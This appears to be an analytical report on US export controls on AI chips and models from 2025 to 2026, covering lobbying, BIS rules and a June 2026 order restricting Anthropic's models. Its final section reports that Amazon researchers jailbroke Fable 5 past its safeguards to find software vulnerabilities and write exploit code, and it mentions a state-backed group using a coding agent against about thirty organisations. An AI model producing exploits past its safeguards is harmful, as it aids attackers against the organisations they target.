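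Their support complicates Olson's picture of a concentrated industry facing a dispersed public. A restriction can create winners as large and well organised as the losers, and the two sides may then limit each other's influence. But such allies support only the restrictions that suit them. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, lists Microsoft among the companies that the next round of bills could hurt, because it builds data centres abroad.

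Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to strip the GAIN AI Act from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Members of Congress try to attach other legislation to this annual defence bill because it always passes. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia spent roughly $5 million on all its lobbying that year, so it must have spent less on this act. Negotiators left the act out of the text they published on 7 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). The next day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

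### Whether the controls help Huawei

Nvidia's main argument for that decision was that barring American companies from selling in China would leave the market to Huawei, which could spend the profits on improving its chips. Chinese programmers who now write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would learn to write for Huawei's instead, and Huawei would eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries too. The point about software is the strongest part of this argument. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips partly because CUDA is far ahead of any Chinese alternative. That preference can disappear for good once people have switched.

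In his July letter, Moolenaar replied that he expected Huawei's manufacturing partner to produce 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, a year in which American companies planned to install more than 14 million AI processors. In December he responded to press reports that Huawei's recent progress had helped persuade Trump to allow the H200 sales. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he attributed that progress to a chip that Huawei had obtained illegally, using shell companies to buy from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected Huawei's next chip, which would depend on Chinese factories alone, to be worse.

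If Moolenaar was right about its source, Huawei's progress was evidence of weak enforcement, not evidence that the controls had failed to hold back Chinese factories. IFP's forecast for Huawei also suggests that the controls will hold those factories back, at least until late 2027.

Beijing's behaviour is a further difficulty for Nvidia. After the H20 reversal, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told domestic companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). If Beijing will protect Huawei's market whenever it chooses, lifting the American controls cannot remove that protection, though the restrictions could also be a sign that Nvidia is right and that the Chinese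 government sees imports as a threat to Huawei. China may also have been holding out for better chips, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, which gives it about 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Trump said 25 per cent of the sales would go to the United States. The government collects the money through an import tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to foreign buyers. This avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

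The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the decision into its regulations in January 2026, offering case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the limits look as if somebody drew them round the two chips that the rule names. An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to meet all of these conditions:

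- Report how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers, give the chip's specifications and explain any change to them since launch.
- Certify that the exports will neither delay American orders nor take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Show that it stays within the 50 per cent quota, which BIS measures in computing power and counts from the chip's launch.
- Confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use, and that no blacklisted or military party will own them or use them remotely.
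- Submit the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers.
- List the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is.
- Where the buyer rents out computing power, verify that it will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or let barred parties use them remotely.
- Describe the physical security of the site.
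- Have an independent laboratory test samples from every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial interest in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason.

The quota rules out the approach Nvidia had used since 2022, which was to design chips specifically for China. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota, set at half of those sales, is zero. The rule's summary also limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A company with a popular older chip starts with a large allowance because the chip's American sales are counted from launch.

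The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' facilities outside China and Macau. On paper, Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

The only outside check that the rule requires on every shipment is a laboratory's examination of the chip, but the security concern is mainly about who uses the chip and for what. BIS promises to confirm the other certifications routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. That is hard to do in China, where BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers it has licensed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

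### What BIS approved, and who commented on the conditions

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legislative authority to publish licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about 26 per cent. The records run from December 2025 to May 2026, so the remaining applications may have been pending rather than refused.

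The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31 per cent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying, and the January rule excludes military users, a narrower group. But a review that treats listed companies as ordinary commercial customers has to rely heavily on their assurances about how they will use the chips.

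Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had reached a buyer by May. It also reports that Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of how BIS used its discretion than of how much computing power China gained.

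Buyers also gave feedback on the terms. Teter answered questions from four members of Congress behind closed doors on 2 December 2026, and the committee circulated a summary. According to the summary, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions for the sales in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, for comments, and the companies supplied edits. At Kessler's request, Teter presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with US agencies. It is unknown whether the final conditions included any of the edits.

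A Commerce Department spokesman defended the process in Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie*, a French version of the same Reuters report. He said that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with each applicant, and that the result protected national security. Consulting buyers has some merit, because they know which conditions their data centres can physically meet, and a condition that cannot be met protects nobody. But the conditions were meant to restrain these buyers, and no one with the opposite interest was consulted in a comparable way. BIS had also issued the January rule without a public comment period, as the export control statute allows, so critics had no docket in which to respond. The summary comes from a committee whose chairman sponsors a bill to restrict the sales, and the full testimony is not public.

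### Toolmakers and foreign-owned plants

Foreign governments have influenced the exemptions from controls on chipmaking equipment more than lobbyists have. Because Japanese and Dutch companies make tools that American firms cannot replace, the United States negotiated with both countries to align their controls with its own. When BIS extended its rules in December 2024 to foreign-made tools containing American technology, it exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

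The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and need a steady supply of tools for their plants. BIS first exempted some foreign-owned plants from the controls, then made the Korean ones validated end users. In September 2025 it withdrew that status, effective at the end of the year. Reuters reported in late December that Washington had instead given both companies annual licences for 2026. The plants kept running, but the companies now have to reapply every year, which gives them and the South Korean government a continuing reason to lobby.

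AMEC, one of China's leading makers of chip tools, stayed on the validated end-user list until December 2024, more than two years after the United States began trying to slow the Chinese chip industry. This could have happened without lobbying, because an approval with no expiry date lasts until an official acts to remove it.

### The three bills and the reversal of late 2026

Congress had been trying to take some of these decisions away from BIS since the H200 announcement. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and Roll Call (2026) reported that his committee, House Foreign Affairs, approved it in January by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition. The original bill required 30 days' notice to Congress before BIS could license advanced chips for China and six other countries, much as the government must notify Congress of arms sales. It also contained an exemption,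 likely to appeal to large cloud companies, that the committee said would speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies that met security and ownership standards.

The committee approved two more bills in the spring, announcing them in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) and *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, to combat smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking tools. It would not restrict Nvidia's sales, and its supporters say it could slow the Chinese chipmakers that compete with Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

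All three bills entered the Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, and the chip companies tried to repeat their success from the previous year. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to get the AI OVERWATCH provisions removed and the Chip Security Act changed, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Politico report. They argued that overly broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development.

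Two events then changed the politics. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair. Trump said Huang had told him he had not known the person was a spy. China rejects the allegation. Days after the report, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress for the term beginning in January, partly by campaigning against the AI industry.

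The report mattered for export policy because US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. According to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler allowed the Nvidia lawyer to speak to the officials running that investigation, who told Teter it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. Lau and colleagues cite a Times report that the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers had made contact. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. This does not show that Nvidia obtained leniency for its customer. However, a uniform rule on chips does not limit this kind of access, because the access concerns enforcement against a single company.

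In mid-November BIS issued a rule against Chinese companies renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and on 23 November it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its blacklist. An industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud providers to install its own tracking software. It also signalled that it could support government limits on exports to US adversaries.

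The White House did not campaign against the bills as it had against the GAIN AI Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House supplied language for the AI OVERWATCH Act on overseas data centres and technical comments on the MATCH Act, without endorsing either. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep the three bills in the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. According to Eastland, the bills changed little during the negotiations.

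One of those changes was a concession to toolmakers. The earlier wording of the MATCH Act would have barred companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on silicon, from servicing equipment already in China. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. Congress has replaced that uniform ban with a rule that lets these companies apply for US permission to do the work, and licensing is the kind of decision companies lobby over.

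Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ on how long its ban would last. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Eastland reported three days later, after the final negotiations, that the bill would block chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, so by Eastland's account the H200 would seem to remain under BIS's case-by-case policy. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so that part of the bill forbids little that the administration had been planning to allow. But it would prevent BIS from later allowing those sales on its own, as a law of Congress did for satellites from 1999.

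As of 4 December 2026, none of the three bills had become law. Negotiators expected to publish the defence package within days. Both houses would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

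## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the rule that replaced it in 2026

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without bringing any into China. A foreign subsidiary can buy them for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, or the company can rent time on someone else's chips there, which is called remote access. US officials have therefore tried two approaches to chip sales to the rest of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for the most powerful chips in every country but exempted most buyers. The Trump administration never enforced it. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 is aimed mainly at remote access and exempts systems that recommend products and videos.

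### A licence for every country, with exemptions

Earlier controls dealt with small numbers of chips reaching a few hostile countries. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that large clusters of chips carried some risk almost anywhere, because thieves or smugglers could pass the chips, or the models trained on them, to China. BIS therefore required a licence to export chips above the main 3A090 thresholds to any country. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. But BIS wanted American and allied companies to keep building data centres abroad, so it divided countries into three groups and wrote exemptions for each kind of trade it considered safe.

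- Allies. These were the United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the 27 members of the European Union. A company based in one of them could buy chips for use there without a licence. It had to certify that it would not pass them to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model.
- Arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau. The existing restrictions stayed in place.
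- The middle group. This was everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

A buyer in the middle group could get chips for a data centre in several ways. The last column of the table divides each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Route | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,699 |
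| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | about 49,900 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 25% of the company's computing power outside the allied group, and 7% in any one country there | depends on the company |

For small orders, the buyer certified that its purchases from all sellers that year totalled no more than 26.9 million TPP, and the exporter sent BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. The limit applied to each owner of chips, so a smuggler with ten shell companies could have ordered nearly 17,000 H100s without a licence. The AI developer Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked BIS in 2025 to lower the limit.

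Another exception covered manufacturing. Without it, a server factory in Malaysia would have needed licences for the chips it assembled, and those chips would have used up Malaysia's allowance. Private companies outside the arms-embargoed group of countries could receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but could not use them to train AI models. They had to update their records of incoming and outgoing chips at least every six months.

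Validated end users went through the heaviest checks and could get the most chips. The universal scheme gave a company from an allied country one approval for data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group, but the company had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. It also had to keep at least 75 per cent of its computing power inside the allied group and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States as well. The national scheme set a ceiling on computing power for each company in each country. BIS set these ceilings to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need.

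The allowance for ordinary licences was the same for every country in the middle group, regardless of population. Malta could have had one H100 for about every 11 people, and India one for every 29,000. A government could double its country's allowance by negotiating security assurances that the United States accepted.

### Who gained and who objected

Nvidia objected because the limits would reduce its sales. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule "misguided" on the day the Biden administration announced it. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, had written a week earlier that the rule would give much of the global chip market to Chinese companies. That was unlikely in the short run, given IFP's estimate that China made only a few per cent as many AI chips as the United States.

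Governments in the middle group disliked their ranking as well as the limits. The rule ranked 17 EU members, including Poland, below their neighbours, even though the EU is supposed to be a single market. Two European commissioners protested the day it was issued.

Critics also argued that the rule favoured the largest cloud companies. The universal scheme's limits were percentages of what a company already owned, so they grew with its size. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 in one middle-group country, more than that country's whole allowance for ordinary licences, while a company with 50,000 could have put only 3,500 there. Companies from the middle group could not apply for this scheme.

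The national scheme weakens the charge that the rule favored large companies, because its ceiling was the same for companies of every size. By 2027, any company approved under it could have had about 320,000 H100s in one country. Under the universal scheme, a company would have had to own about 4.6 million to put that many in one country. The rule could therefore have allowed a regional cloud company more chips in its home country than Microsoft. But for a small company, the application was probably a bigger obstacle than the ceiling, because the legal and security work costs it nearly as much as it costs a large one.

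In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the quantity limits on the middle group and keep the security conditions, even though Microsoft should have been among the rule's main beneficiaries. His request does not refute the charge, since a company can gain on its rivals under a rule and still prefer no limits.

The free-rider effect, which should discourage lobbying for repeal, seems to have done little to protect this rule. Nvidia had enough at stake to campaign alone, and many governments shared its complaint and could reach the White House without lobbyists.

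### The gap for Chinese companies' subsidiaries

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The rule's ordinary allowance for the country was about 50,000 chips over three years. Validated end users could have received more under the rule, but a government with something to offer could now negotiate its own terms.

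The announcement also cast doubt on an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company was. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another section of the regulations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy chips that its parent could not.

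BIS took more than a year to answer. On Sunday, 31 May 2026, it published guidance that the requirement had stayed in force throughout, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode recorded soon afterwards, calls the guidance a "Sunday emergency patch". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to how BIS rolled back the Diffusion Rule.

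It is unclear how many chips passed through the gap. The largest Chinese companies may not have relied on it. BIS's January 2026 rule set a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities abroad, which would have been pointless if those shipments needed no licence. According to ChinaTalk, records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all of those applications without action. Smaller companies may have read the May 2025 announcement as more permissive. The gap came from a change in drafting, and nobody needed to lobby for it.

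### The trigger for remote access

BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. It puts the share at about a third, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s, for clusters able to train the most advanced models.

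BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS named the National Security Council and the Treasury as the bodies that had ordered the rule and drafted it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this wording as a sign that departments had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. ChinaTalk reports that critics had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling action on smuggled chips. Companies had directed much of their lobbying at Commerce, and the rule came when other parts of the government took over.

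An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit equals 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, according to National Law Review (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across them.

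The Diffusion Rule's small-order limit was 26.9 million TPP, and lawyers have pointed out that the new figure is less than half of that. But the old limit covered what a buyer could purchase in a year, and Chinese companies could not use it. The new limit covers what they can use at one time.

Exporters must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the centre does not supply these checks, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. After the sale, a data centre that takes on a Chinese customer above the limit needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Centres that already have such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect.

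No licence exceptions apply to this control unless BIS says otherwise. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year, and ChinaTalk notes that BIS will review them case by case without stating which factors it will consider. Each applicant will be seeking permission that its rivals won't share, so the free-rider effect will do little to limit lobbying.

The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because BIS regulates exports and the chips there have not left the country. Chinese companies can still rent those chips, while the data centres' foreign competitors need a licence to provide the same service. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this.

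### BIS's authority and its reading of the 2023 rule

BIS may not have the power to do all of this. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress had not enacted the bill when BIS went ahead. The export control statute of 2018 shields most BIS actions from ordinary court review, so a challenger would probably have to show that the agency had acted outside its powers altogether.

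BIS also announced that much of this renting had been illegal since 2023. The older rule covers chips exported "for" a Chinese company, and BIS now reads it to include chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advised violators to report themselves. Lawyers in National Law Review were openly sceptical, since companies had reasonably thought that renting was allowed. Data-centre operators and exporters that relied on that understanding may now have to negotiate with BIS over their past conduct.

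### Five countries, preapproved buyers and chip designers

The rule separately requires a licence for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers these countries likely smuggling routes. They also hold most of the known computing capacity that Chinese tenants rent abroad. ChinaTalk, using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the tracked foreign computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

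The 2026 rule exempts buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers must file monthly reports that name the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An American company can therefore bring any number of chips into Malaysia, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor has to apply and wait. The Diffusion Rule had let American companies place only 7 per cent of their computing power there and treated Japanese companies similarly. The charge of favouring American cloud companies fits the 2026 rule better than the Diffusion Rule, although small American companies can use the new exemption too.

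American ownership of chips does not determine who uses them. Oracle reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent for five years, then cancelled in early November 2026 after US officials raised concerns. If those chips were at least as powerful as an H100, the lease was more than a hundred times the new limit. The remote-access control covers such leases because it has no exception for American operators.

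Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that shipments to the United Arab Emirates are treated differently, needing a licence unless everyone in the transaction is on a preapproved list. Companies left off the list therefore have a reason to lobby to be added.

The rule's third target is chips that Chinese companies design themselves and have made abroad. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to ChinaTalk, factories and packaging companies could previously clear chips for Chinese designers by certifying them. Under the new rule, they need a licence to hand over certain powerful chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Only designers headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country in one of two BIS groups can qualify as authorised. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli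 designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. They could ask BIS to add Israel to the eligible countries, or each could seek its own approval. The free-rider effect would favour individual approval, because adding Israel would also help companies that had not lobbied for it.

Chinese phone makers have a similar reason to lobby. TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for other companies, have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers including Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Xiaomi already employed lobbyists in Washington and recently added Bryan Lanza, a former adviser to Trump. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but slowly.

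### The exemption for commercial recommender systems

A data centre can give a restricted company more than 12 million TPP without a licence if the company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". The rule defines this as "SI tools" (SI, short for super intelligence, is the rule's name for AI) that are "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to choose and rank the goods, services or posts a user sees, based on users' behaviour, their past purchases or the features of the items. Systems that generate new content, or incorporate a model that can, do not qualify, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS online.

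There is a sensible case for the exemption, since recommending videos has little obvious military use and licensing officers can better spend their time on things other than reviewing online shops. But an H100 used to rank videos can also be used to train a language model.

Only restricted companies needed this exemption, so American social media companies gain nothing from it as users. The most likely beneficiary is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance. DayOne and whoever sells chips for its sites would also benefit. But ByteDance also develops some of China's leading language models, so it has both an exempt use for the chips and a restricted one.

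The two uses are also becoming harder to tell apart. Older recommender systems looked little like language models because they relied on huge tables of numbers describing users and items, with a fairly small neural network on top. In 2025 Kuaishou, a rival of ByteDance, described OneRec, a system that generates the identifiers of the videos to show, much as a language model generates words. It only suggests existing videos, as the exemption requires, but it uses a generative model to do so. BIS will have to decide whether such systems qualify, and the decision could be worth a great deal to the companies that use them.

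An exporter trying in good faith to verify exclusive use sells hardware to a data centre, which rents it to the customer. The exporter can ask for contracts and a description of the software but can't see what runs. The data centre's operator can monitor power use and network traffic. Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they constantly exchange results, whereas the workload from serving recommendations varies with user activity and drops at night. These signals could reveal a cluster that only trains language models, but they are much less useful for detecting part-time training of language models, especially since recommender systems need training too.

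Even part-time use of exempt chips for language models could matter. A company with 10,000 H100s under the exemption might use them for language models 5 per cent of the time, or about 18 days a year. The chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in that time at their theoretical peak, above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. At a third of the peak, they would still reach about half the threshold. An inspector would need tamper-proof records of every job, or direct access to the machines, to detect such use.

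The rule leaves that problem to BIS. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could turn the exemption into "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". ChinaTalk's model roughly estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's most advanced computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the exemption spared 30 points, the delay would be a little over three months shorter. The estimate also depends on uncertain assumptions about smuggling and licensing.

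The Commerce Department may not strictly enforce the rule either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down during the Megaspeed scandal, but a week after the rule came out, Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating him. ChinaTalk now doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule.

None of the published analyses of the rule, by ChinaTalk or by the law firms, identifies anyone who asked for the recommender exemption. ByteDance, DayOne or a chip seller had a motive to ask for it, but that does not show that any of them did. Officials at the Treasury or the National Security Council may have added it unprompted, to avoid disrupting consumer apps. Lobbying reports are unlikely to settle the question, since filers do not have to disclose which provision a client wanted. BIS also issued the rule before taking comments, so there was no earlier docket in which a request would have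 appeared. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and companies can now publicly ask for a wider or narrower definition.

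## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

In June 2026, five months before BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips, its parent, the Commerce Department, restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI models. The order applied to no other developer and covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries. The first exemptions came after 14 days, and the order ended after 18.

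Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, which uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check for risky cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model.

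### Three letters in 18 days

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners working in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export".

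| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person; Anthropic shuts it off for all users | The same |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn; available again from 1 July | Controls withdrawn; Anthropic still coordinates with the government on who gets access |

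Anthropic could not apply the order as Lutnick wrote it. The letter arrived at 5.21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a customer's later court complaint put the time allowed at about 90 minutes. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also come from other companies' software, such as coding tools and automated agents (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the people behind those too. It switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

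### The Amazon report

Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

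The two sides disagree about what followed. The administration says Anthropic failed to take the concern seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the results. But within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company.

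The fear behind the order was reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A jailbreak that gave such a group everything Mythos 5 can do would be serious. The dispute is over whether Amazon's jailbreak came close to that, and the government did not publish its evidence.

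If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, foreign users lost nothing that they could not get from China. This foreign availability argument is much stronger for the behaviour Amazon found than for the full abilities of Mythos 5. In July, British and American government testers gave a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's engine. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of them, while the best closed models, run with some safeguards off, averaged 20.

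### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick claimed two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

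The main objection is that nothing had been exported. Developers such as Anthropic typically keep a model's weights on servers in the United States, and users abroad send requests and receive answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The pending Remote Access Security Act supported the same reading. The chip rule BIS issued in November at least concerned hardware that had left the country.

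It was also unclear what the order controlled. In export law, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other product, and Lutnick did not name one. The Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, but not the service of answering questions.

Another objection is that Lutnick used the military intelligence rule, which is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, to require licences for Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Two Republicans and two Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had carried out the interagency review and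 public notice that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology.

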